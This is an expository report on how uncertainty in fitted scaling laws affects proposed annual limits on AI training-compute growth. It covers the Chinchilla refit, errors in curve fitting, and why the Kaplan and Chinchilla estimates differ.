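# Extrapolation uncertainty in scaling laws used to set limits on training-compute growth

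## Limits on compute growth and the forecasts they rest on

A compute growth limit allows the largest permitted AI training run to grow by no more than a set factor each year. Its supporters want to slow the arrival of more capable AI systems. Because the limit restricts only compute, a regulator needs a forecast to know what the next permitted model will be able to do. That forecast usually starts from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to past training runs and then extend to larger ones. The extension may be wrong, and how wrong it could be affects how fast a limit should let compute grow.

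### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A developer trains a language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, and write 3e23 for 3 followed by 23 zeros. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that OpenAI had used 3e23 FLOP for GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023. That is an increase by a factor of about 67, or 1.8 OOM, in under three years.

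Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI calls it log-perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a geometric average probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Loss is hard to interpret partly because this difference looks small, yet users found the two models very different.

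A scaling law predicts loss from model size, data or compute. Most scaling laws contain a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose a laboratory trains three models and measures their reducible loss, the part that more compute can lower:

- 1e22 FLOP: 1.00
- 1e23 FLOP: 0.89
- 1e24 FLOP: 0.79

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.89. With logarithmic scales on both axes the three points lie on a straight line of slope −0.05, so reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), and 0.05 is the loss exponent (gamma). Extending the line by one more factor of ten gives 0.71 at 1e25 FLOP, a size that the laboratory has never trained. The full formula adds a loss floor (E), the part that no amount of scale removes according to the fit:

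L(C) = E + k·C^(−gamma)

With a floor of 1.5, total loss in the example falls from 2.50 at 1e22 FLOP to 2.21 at 1e25.

### The proposal of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

The clearest statement of a growth limit is a forum post from March 2023, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), which proposed that humanity keep growth in training-run compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 until 2050. This limit is equivalent to growth of 58% a year, a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of 100 each decade. Nardo credits the figure to Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and says that machine-learning compute grew at this rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom.

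A growth rate needs a starting point. Nardo took 1e24 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2022, which gives a ceiling in year t of

C_max(t) = 10^(24 + 0.2·(t − 2022)) FLOP

She chose a past date because, if the starting point were the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a laxer limit would gain by delaying the talks.

The middle column below gives ceilings from *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. For comparison, the right-hand column extrapolates from the same starting point at 5x a year, the current growth rate according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

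| Year | Ceiling at 0.2 OOM a year (FLOP) | Growth of 5x a year from the same start (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0e24 | 1.0e24 |
| 2024 | 2.5e24 | 2.5e25 |
| 2026 | 6.3e24 | 6.3e26 |
| 2027 | 1.0e25 | 3.1e27 |
| 2030 | 4.0e25 | 3.9e29 |
| 2032 | 1.0e26 | – |
| 2050 | 4.0e29 | – |

Growth of 5x a year is 0.7 OOM, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, so compute is almost certainly growing much faster than Nardo's limit. Nardo's earlier figure for the growth rate was 0.5 OOM a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reports peak growth of 2x a year for mobile phone adoption and 1.5x for installed solar capacity. Nardo's limit would hold the growth of AI training compute to about the pace of solar power in the 2000s.

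Developers passed the ceilings long ago. Nardo used an estimate of 2.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4, somewhat above Epoch's, and found that under her target OpenAI would have released it on 29 March 2029. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported about 30 public models above 1e25 FLOP as of April 2025, including two above 1e26. Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch, took about 5e26 FLOP, which the formula would first permit in mid-2035. One reader of Nardo's post objected that a ceiling below existing models was unlikely to be adopted, since every company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second place until 2029. Nardo replied that she was proposing a target, like the 2°C climate target, and leaving the policies to others.

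No government appears to have put a limit on compute growth into force. Laws such as the EU AI Act use compute thresholds to decide which models they cover, not to limit growth. The nearest idea under discussion in late 2026 is Pachocki's call for common limits that developers would set partly by loss. He did not specify a first level or a starting date, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

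### From permitted compute to a judgement of risk

To judge how a given ceiling would affect safety, a regulator has to infer loss from compute, then capability from loss, then the chance of serious harm from capability.

Scaling laws address the step from compute to loss. Researchers fit them to a limited number of training runs, so the constants have sampling error, and a different set of runs would have given slightly different values. There may also be form error, where the chosen formula does not hold outside the range of the data. Both errors matter in practice. The two best-known scaling laws, Kaplan's of 2020 and Chinchilla's of 2022, gave very different advice on how large a model to train with a given budget.

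A fitted law also holds for only one way of building models, and the methods keep improving. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a developer whose raw FLOP could grow by only 58% a year would still gain as much each year as from a 4.7-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods. Without the limit, the figure would be about 15. Nardo anticipated this problem and suggested measuring an "effective training footprint". When a major algorithmic innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, this measure multiplies a model's counted FLOP by the same factor. But if regulators counted the whole threefold gain this way, raw compute would have to shrink by almost half every year. Whether the target means slow growth or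 steep contraction therefore depends on how the footprint is defined, and Nardo deliberately kept that definition out of the target.

Recent disclosures suggest that this effect is large. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These are trends over time, so they do not directly test a scaling law in compute, but anyone who had extended the 2022–2025 line by a year would still have been badly wrong. Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*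 that OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. The published figures do not separate the effects of the two.

Predicting capability from loss adds a separate uncertainty, because even a perfect forecast of loss would not determine what a model can do. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. This second stage leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to figures IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o has 127 points and o1 has 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The best ECI score has risen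 by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 15.5-point difference equals roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

Even with the training method held fixed, capability is harder to predict than loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted loss for runs with about 300 times the compute of the runs used for fitting, but predicted average error on practical tasks for runs with only about 20 times the compute. An average also gives little information about any one ability. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 and says that OpenAI does not know what they will be.

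The last inference, from capability to risk, is a judgement about who has access to the model, how good the safeguards are, and how the model behaves when nobody is checking. More training runs do not narrow this uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, describes the pace of progress as an imperfect proxy for risk and suggests that independent assessors estimate the risk directly. In its worked example, which uses numbers for illustration only, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed and at about 40% under a well-run system of risk limits. Assessors who agree completely about what a model can do could still disagree by this much about the danger.

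### Whether a limit needs a forecast at all

Someone could accept all of this and still want the limit, for a reason that depends little on the accuracy of scaling laws. If safety research and public institutions are behind, a slower pace gives them time to catch up, whatever the next model can do.

Nardo offers no specific justification for her proposed target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, because she wants people with different reasons to agree on one number. Her own remarks are more about time than capability. She thinks an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so exceeding the target would bring little benefit.

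Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the case more fully for a limit on loss. They concede that companies could game the measure and that it would not capture progress made after pretraining. Companies would also keep discovering better algorithms that they could not yet use, and this overhang could produce a sudden jump if the limit ended or someone broke it. They still support the limit because they think an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, reason similarly about capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They expect a 15% cap to delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, think that a year is probably too little, and want governments to use the time to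 build something more durable.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that an uncertain forecast rules out a limit, since not knowing what the next model can do is hardly a reason to build it sooner. But the argument only supports slowing growth and doesn't show by how much. A limit of 0.1 OOM a year gives more time than one of 0.2, and a complete halt gives more still. Another reader asked Nardo why she wanted a fixed exponential when she could ask for a moratorium until understanding had improved, and the need for more time doesn't answer that question. Her figure comes from Sevilla's suggestion and matches an old growth rate, and neither involves an estimate of what a model trained with 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP can do.

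The argument also contains forecasts, including Larsen and Dean's one-year delay and any comparison between the time gained now and the jump later. Hardware trends show how much these forecasts can matter. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, so a developer could keep up with a 58% annual limit on compute growth by increasing its training budget by only 6% a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continued under the limit, the ratio of new computing power to the largest permitted run would rise tenfold in five years, and the temptation to break the rule would rise too. A limit might well depress chip sales, which would make the overhang smaller. A regulator would want to estimate the overhang before choosing the limit.

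Forecasts are also used to anticipate what each compute step, the increase that the limit permits from one year to the next, may bring. In the invented example above, with a loss exponent of 0.05, a 58% step lowers reducible loss by 2.3% and a fivefold step lowers it by 7.7%, so one year of growth at the current pace equals about three and a half years under the limit. A regulator cannot tell from these figures whether a 2.3% improvement is harmless. Pachocki describes a model with a loss of about 0.76 that, after an upgrade, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. If something comparable could happen in cyberattack or AI research, the people responsible for safeguards need to know before the run which abilities to test for and how far the result might plausibly exceed the central forecast.

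## How a scaling law is fitted, and how the fitting changes the answer

The worked example in the previous section assumed a loss exponent of 0.05 and a loss floor of 1.5. For a real forecast, researchers must estimate these constants from training runs, and the result depends partly on choices they make after the runs finish. The best-documented case is the scaling law that DeepMind tested in 2022 by training a language model called Chinchilla. Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI refitted it to most of the same runs and found a higher loss floor, a steeper curve and much wider error bars.

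### From training runs to five constants

A fit needs runs that vary both the size of the model and the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Parameters (N) are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens (D) are the pieces of text that the model learns to predict. Researchers differ on which parameters to count, and this is one reason why Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's disagree. Training compute follows approximately from N and D:

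C = 6ND

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this estimate against a full count for six models, and the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

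The next choice is the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues used

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of text. The fit has to find five constants: E, A, B, α and β. Theory gives only loose guidance. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results for simpler settings in which both exponents would be about 0.5, but their own fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. The formula also assumes that extra text lowers the loss of a small model by as much as that of a large one.

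No set of constants will match every run exactly, so researchers need a rule for adding up the misses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, which makes each miss roughly a percentage. They then applied the Huber loss, which measures how badly the curve fits and is separate from the language model's own loss. The Huber loss squares small misses but grows only linearly beyond a cutoff, here about 0.1%. A 2% miss therefore counts about 39 times as much as a 0.1% miss, rather than the 400 times it would with plain squares, which could let a few odd runs dominate the fit. When they tried a higher cutoff, the curve followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly.

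An optimiser then searches for the constants that give the smallest total error. Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, an algorithm that starts from a guess and adjusts it to reduce the error until further steps bring almost no improvement. It can stop at constants that are better than any close to them but not the best overall, so they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

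The last step is to estimate the sampling error, usually with a bootstrap. Researchers resample their runs with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refit the formula. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the fitted constants gives the error bars. A bootstrap cannot detect form error, because every refit uses the same formula. Its error bars are also meaningless if the optimiser isn't working.

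### The allocation exponent and the loss exponent

A developer with a fixed compute budget wants the N and D that give the lowest loss. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model means less text. Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

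N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best model size therefore grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^(1−a), where the allocation exponent is a = β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and a developer should increase model size and the number of tokens at the same rate.

To get the loss exponent, put the best N and D back into the formula. The model-size term is then proportional to C^(−α·a) and the data term to C^(−β·(1−a)). Both exponents come to −αβ/(α+β), so the two terms shrink together and

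L(C) = E + k·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is the single-variable law from the previous section, and γ here is the exponent of reducible loss. The law applies only to models with the best ratio of model size to training text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, γ is about 0.155, so ten times the compute lowers reducible loss by 30%.

### Three estimates of the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. In the envelope method, they trained each model size for four different training lengths and found which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A power law fitted to the sizes of those models gave a = 0.50.

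In the IsoFLOP method, the Chinchilla team fixed nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took its minimum as the best size. The minima gave a = 0.49. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) suggests that this is the most widely adopted of the three methods, and finds that the parabola can bias the result, for instance when α and β differ greatly.

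The parametric method, the five-constant fit described above, gave a = 0.46. The small differences between these values of a lead to wider gaps between the methods' predictions as scale increases. A trillion-parameter model becomes the best choice at 1.3e26 FLOP under the envelope method, 1.6e26 under IsoFLOP and 5.7e26 under the parametric fit.

DeepMind tested the advice to train smaller models on more text by giving Chinchilla the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. This result strongly supported the advice but only weakly tested the parametric fit, which had put the best size for that budget at 40 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. A regulator would still depend on the parametric fit, because the envelope and IsoFLOP methods find the best model size without predicting its loss.

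### The replication by Epoch AI

Hoffmann and colleagues published their runs as dots in a figure, where position showed model size and compute and colour showed loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 runs from the dots' coordinates and colours in the figure file. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had unusually high losses and very little training text for their model size, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

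| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 | 1293.2 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 | – |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | – |

The differences in A, B and α could be due to chance, but those in E and β almost certainly are not. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' test, sampling error would produce a difference this large about once in ten thousand cases for β, and far less often for E.

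Part of the trouble was that the printed paper rounds β to 0.28, while a comment in its source files gives 0.2849. For a run on 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the data term 13% too large and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. It accounts for most of the poor fit to the data, and anyone who used the printed constants got predictions that were systematically too high.

The unrounded constants still fitted worse than they should have, because the optimiser had stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over their runs instead of summing it. With over 400 runs, this made every improvement over 400 times smaller, and the optimiser stopped when improvements became small. Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed the cause after the first version of the replication appeared.

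The same fault made the original error bars too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their data 100 times, but in each resample the optimiser stopped before the constants could move far from their starting values. They reported an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes the 0.456 given by their own unrounded constants. Besiroglu and colleagues ran 4,000 bootstraps to completion and got an interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have needed 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

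The published constants recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with the envelope and IsoFLOP methods. This mismatch was a sign, visible before the refit, that the constants might be wrong. The refit also gives about 20, which is good evidence that its constants are closer to the truth. They are still imprecise, and for runs of 1e26 FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

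For a compute limit, the higher loss floor matters more than the change in a. At 1e21 FLOP, which is within the range of the data, the two sets of constants predict almost the same loss at the best model size for that compute, 2.30 and 2.31. At 1e26 FLOP, the published constants predict 1.79 and the refit predicts 1.88. With the published constants, a loss of 1.88 takes about 2e24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. Under Nardo's limit of 0.2 OOM a year, a factor of 50 is more than eight years of growth.

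Other researchers had already used the published constants. In a summary for Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of inference costs and the carbon footprint of training, and their own institute's upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a post on a software-engineering blog, describes a second extraction of the data from the same figure. At first, its model sizes differed by about 10% from those in the first extraction. The blogger had assumed that a dashed line marked 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu argued that the line was slightly lower, and it was at 39.55 billion in another panel of the figure, which was enough to explain the gap. A smaller error remained because some of the axis positions that Besiroglu and colleagues had used did not fit a logarithmic scale. Correcting them changed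 A from 514 to 549 in the blog's version of the fit and left E, α and β unchanged to two decimal places.

The five excluded runs are a bigger concern. When Besiroglu and colleagues put them back, β rose from 0.37 to 0.45 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. Restoring just 2% of the runs therefore shifts β by as much as the whole correction to the published fit did. The advice on model size hardly changes, since a stays at 0.51, but the loss forecast changes more. The new loss floor, E = 1.89, is slightly above the loss that the main refit predicts for a run of 1e26 FLOP.

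### Good fits that disagree

The constants are this unstable because a change in one can be offset by changes in the others. At 10 billion tokens, the published constants and the refit both give 2.275 for the sum of the floor and the data term. Within the range of the data, a curve with a low floor and a gentle slope looks much like one with a high floor and a steep slope, but the two diverge outside that range.

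Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far the standard fitting procedure falls short of the best possible fit. They applied the procedure to four sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. To find the lowest possible error, they divided the space of constants into boxes, calculated the lowest error that any point in each box could have, and discarded every box that could not beat the best fit so far. The standard fits had between 2% and 180% more error than the minimum.

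They then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

Some of this spread may come from poor optimisation. *Ambiguous Fits* averages the error over runs, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, and leaves the optimiser on its default settings, so the optimiser may again have stopped early. But on synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the minimum error that still differed by a factor of 75 in compute. Nobody knows yet whether curves fitted to real runs can differ as much within that tolerance, because the exhaustive search for a five-constant formula exceeded the pair's computing budget.

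R², the usual measure of how well a curve fits, is little help in choosing between scaling-law formulas. On one set of runs, *Skaling* (2026) reports an R² of 0.995 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.998 for an alternative, but the Chinchilla formula's error on models larger than those in the fit was about three times the alternative's.

Advice on how to divide a budget between model size and text is more stable. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters holds up fairly well under the known discrepancies. This is more reassuring for developers, who mainly need the ratio, than for a regulator trying to predict the loss.

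### Choices that papers leave out

Researchers found the Chinchilla errors because the paper described its method in detail and its figure happened to contain the data. Most papers provide less to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a quantitative law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 shared their measurements or models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Among papers that gave the number of data points, most had fewer than 50 for each law. Kaplan's 2020 paper specifies neither the optimiser nor the error measure.

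Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of runs while changing one choice at a time. The sets were the reconstructed Chinchilla data, runs from an earlier study, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they started the optimiser from the published Chinchilla constants, it returned almost the same values, even though a search from the full grid of starting points found a better fit.

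On the reconstructed data, changing only the starting points moved the recommended model size for a budget like Chinchilla's between about 40 billion and 100 billion parameters. On their own runs, the range was 100 billion to 3 trillion, probably in large part because they had few data points and trained their largest model for only one length. Changing the error measure generally mattered less, and replacing an exact count of compute with 6ND made no visible difference. Learning rates and the selection of runs had large effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which A for models trained on Wikipedia is 4.3 million with one selection of runs and 239 with another.

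To make such choices visible, Li and colleagues offer a checklist with four parts:

- the formula, including its assumptions about how the variables interact
- the training runs, including their number and size and the way the authors count parameters and compute
- the measurements, including which checkpoints (saved stages of a run) the authors used and whether they smoothed or interpolated the losses
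- the fitting algorithm, including the error measure, the starting points, any excluded runs and the method of validation

They do not claim that following it produces a correct law. In their refits, reasonable choices gave widely different answers with no clear pattern.

### What to ask of a published fit

A regulator who plans to base a limit on a scaling law should first ask for a table with N, D and the final loss of every run. Refitting a formula takes very little compute compared with training the models, so anyone with the table can try other starting points and error measures. The regulator should also ask for the unrounded constants and the individual bootstrap results. Fits with a high β usually also have a high B and a high E, so a forecaster who uses separate error bars to vary each constant independently will get the wrong range.

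The authors should also show that the optimiser reached the minimum, for example by reporting the lowest error from many starting points and from a second algorithm. With a few hundred runs like Chinchilla's, an 80% interval for a should be a few hundredths wide, so a much narrower one is a warning sign. If they dropped any runs, they should give the fit with and without them.

The most important thing to report is a range for the predicted loss at the compute the regulator intends to permit, covering every set of constants that fits about as well as the best one. Chinchilla's two sets of constants predict losses that differ by only 0.01 at 1e21 FLOP, so a close match to past runs would not have revealed the problem. A better test is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and predict their loss. Most of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey report no meaningful validation.

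## Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla estimates differ

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) put the allocation exponent at 0.73, an estimate that influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Two years later, Chinchilla's runs gave an exponent of 0.46, which a refit raised to 0.51. Researchers have since traced most of the gap in allocation exponents to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and trained its smallest models. The two studies also reported very different loss exponents, partly because those exponents describe different quantities.

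### Two separate disagreements

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while the Chinchilla team found C^0.50. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's law implies a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. Under Chinchilla's law, both increase by a factor of 3.2. For the 5.88e23 FLOP that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, Kaplan's law gives a best size of about 820 billion parameters, compared with the 70 billion that DeepMind used.

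Following Kaplan's law wastes compute. Its recommended model size would leave enough compute to train on about 120 billion tokens, and the refitted Chinchilla constants predict a loss of 2.04 for that combination. A model of the best size would reach the same loss with about 9e22 FLOP. Switching from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's would therefore help a developer as much as a 6.6-fold increase in compute, or four years of growth under Nardo's limit, without using any extra FLOP. The 6.6-fold figure is rough because the Chinchilla study included no model trained on so little text for its size.

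On loss, Kaplan's law is

L ∝ C^(−0.057)

and Chinchilla's is

L − E ∝ C^(−0.155), or C^(−0.178) with the refitted constants.

Kaplan's formula has no loss floor, so its exponent describes total loss. Chinchilla's exponent describes reducible loss. To compare them, one can convert Chinchilla's exponent into a local exponent for total loss, meaning the slope at one point on the curve:

local exponent for total loss = γ·(L − E)/L

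With the refitted constants, reducible loss is 48% of total loss at 1e18 FLOP and 21% at 1e21, so the local exponent for total loss falls from 0.086 to 0.038. Kaplan's exponent of 0.057 lies between these values. A law with a larger published exponent can therefore predict a smaller improvement. From 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla law, which has the larger published exponent, predicts a 7% reduction in total loss, while Kaplan's law predicts a 12% reduction.

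Kaplan's exponents also come in two versions. His team trained most models with a fixed batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. Large batches waste compute on small models, so the team estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches. This adjustment lowered the allocation exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 and the loss exponent from 0.057 to 0.050, and Kaplan and colleagues recommended the adjusted trend for predictions. The usual comparison with Chinchilla combines the adjusted allocation exponent, 0.73, with the unadjusted loss exponent, 0.057.

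### How uncounted embeddings bend the curve

A language model starts with a table of embeddings, which holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team excluded these numbers from both model size and compute because, without them, models with different numbers of layers fell on a single trend. The Chinchilla team counted all parameters.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this difference does to the exponents. If a developer enlarges a model without changing its proportions, the embeddings grow with its width and the rest grows with the cube of its width. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the Chinchilla models and got

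N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. By this formula, embeddings make up 5% of the total when N is 1 billion, half when N is about 10 million, and 83% when N is 1 million. Kaplan's smallest model had 768 counted parameters and, by the same formula, more than 400,000 uncounted ones.

For very small models, then, total size grows only as the cube root of counted size. The model-size term in Chinchilla's law, A/N_total^α, shrinks as N^(−α/3), so α/3 takes the place of α in the allocation exponent:

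a = β/(α/3 + β)

With the refitted constants, the local allocation exponent starts at 0.76 for the smallest models, climbs to almost 1 at about 2 million parameters (counted as Kaplan did), and then falls towards 0.51 as models grow further. A researcher who counts parameters this way is therefore fitting a straight line to a curve.

To find that line's slope, Pearce and Song assumed Chinchilla's law was true and generated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. This is roughly Kaplan's range. They then applied the envelope method, which gave an allocation exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the published ones. Even if Chinchilla's law were exactly right, a careful researcher who left out the embeddings and studied models of these sizes would have got roughly Kaplan's answer.

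When Pearce and Song fitted a curve without a floor to the same simulation, they got a loss exponent of 0.069 with the refitted constants and 0.066 with the published ones. Both are near Kaplan's 0.057, but further from his adjusted figure of 0.050. Over this range of sizes, the curve without a floor matched the simulated losses well as long as compute excluded embeddings. Pearce and Song speculate that this may be why Kaplan's team chose that formula.

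Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on a collection of books. When they counted all the parameters, the allocation exponent was 0.49. Leaving out the embeddings, with nothing else changed, raised it to 0.74. These exponents almost exactly match the Chinchilla and Kaplan estimates, respectively, but a match this close is partly luck. The five models span less than a factor of six in size, their context was only 16 tokens long, and Pearce and Song give no error bars for the exponents.

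### Kaplan's experiment, corrected one step at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to the original. They analysed over 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The models were trained on either OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, or RefinedWeb, which resembles about half of Chinchilla's. They began with Kaplan's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting, then changed them in stages. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals, and the last column gives the RefinedWeb fit extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget of 5.88e23 FLOP.

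| Stage | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 3 trillion (3–4 trillion) |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 787 billion (630–916 billion) |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 292 billion (249–355 billion) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 183 billion (152–240 billion) |
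| Tuned optimiser, no decay | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 77 billion (70–86 billion) |

**Last layer.** The last layer of a model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has as many parameters as the table of token embeddings, and many models use the same parameters for both. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the last layer uses all of its parameters in a multiplication for each token. Kaplan and colleagues listed this multiplication among the operations in running a model but left it out of their compute total. The omission leaves out 94% of the compute in Porian and colleagues' smallest model and 8% in their largest.

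**Warm-up.** At the start of training, developers usually raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, gradually from near zero. Kaplan's team did this over 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At small compute budgets, the best amount of training text was close to 1.6 billion tokens or below it, so small models needed extra text to get through the warm-up. This inflated the apparent need for text at small budgets, so as compute increased, that need appeared to grow slowly and the best model size appeared to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up so that its length in tokens equalled the model's number of parameters.

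**Learning-rate decay.** Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan's schedule spread this decay over 131 billion tokens, but at these budgets the best runs all ended before 10 billion, when the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. The Chinchilla team had suggested that this mismatch explained Kaplan's result. Matching the decay to each run's length lowered the exponent by only 0.03, but that was enough to reduce the recommended size from 292 billion to 183 billion parameters.

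Tuning here means choosing settings for the optimiser that trains the language model, not the one that later fits the scaling law. With Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens, a small model trained on its best amount of text was updated only a few hundred times. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size, a learning rate and a smoothing setting for each model size, using batches of about 41,000 tokens for their 5-million-parameter model. They also went back to a constant learning rate, so the effect of tuning is the change from 292 billion to 77 billion parameters, rather than from 183 billion.

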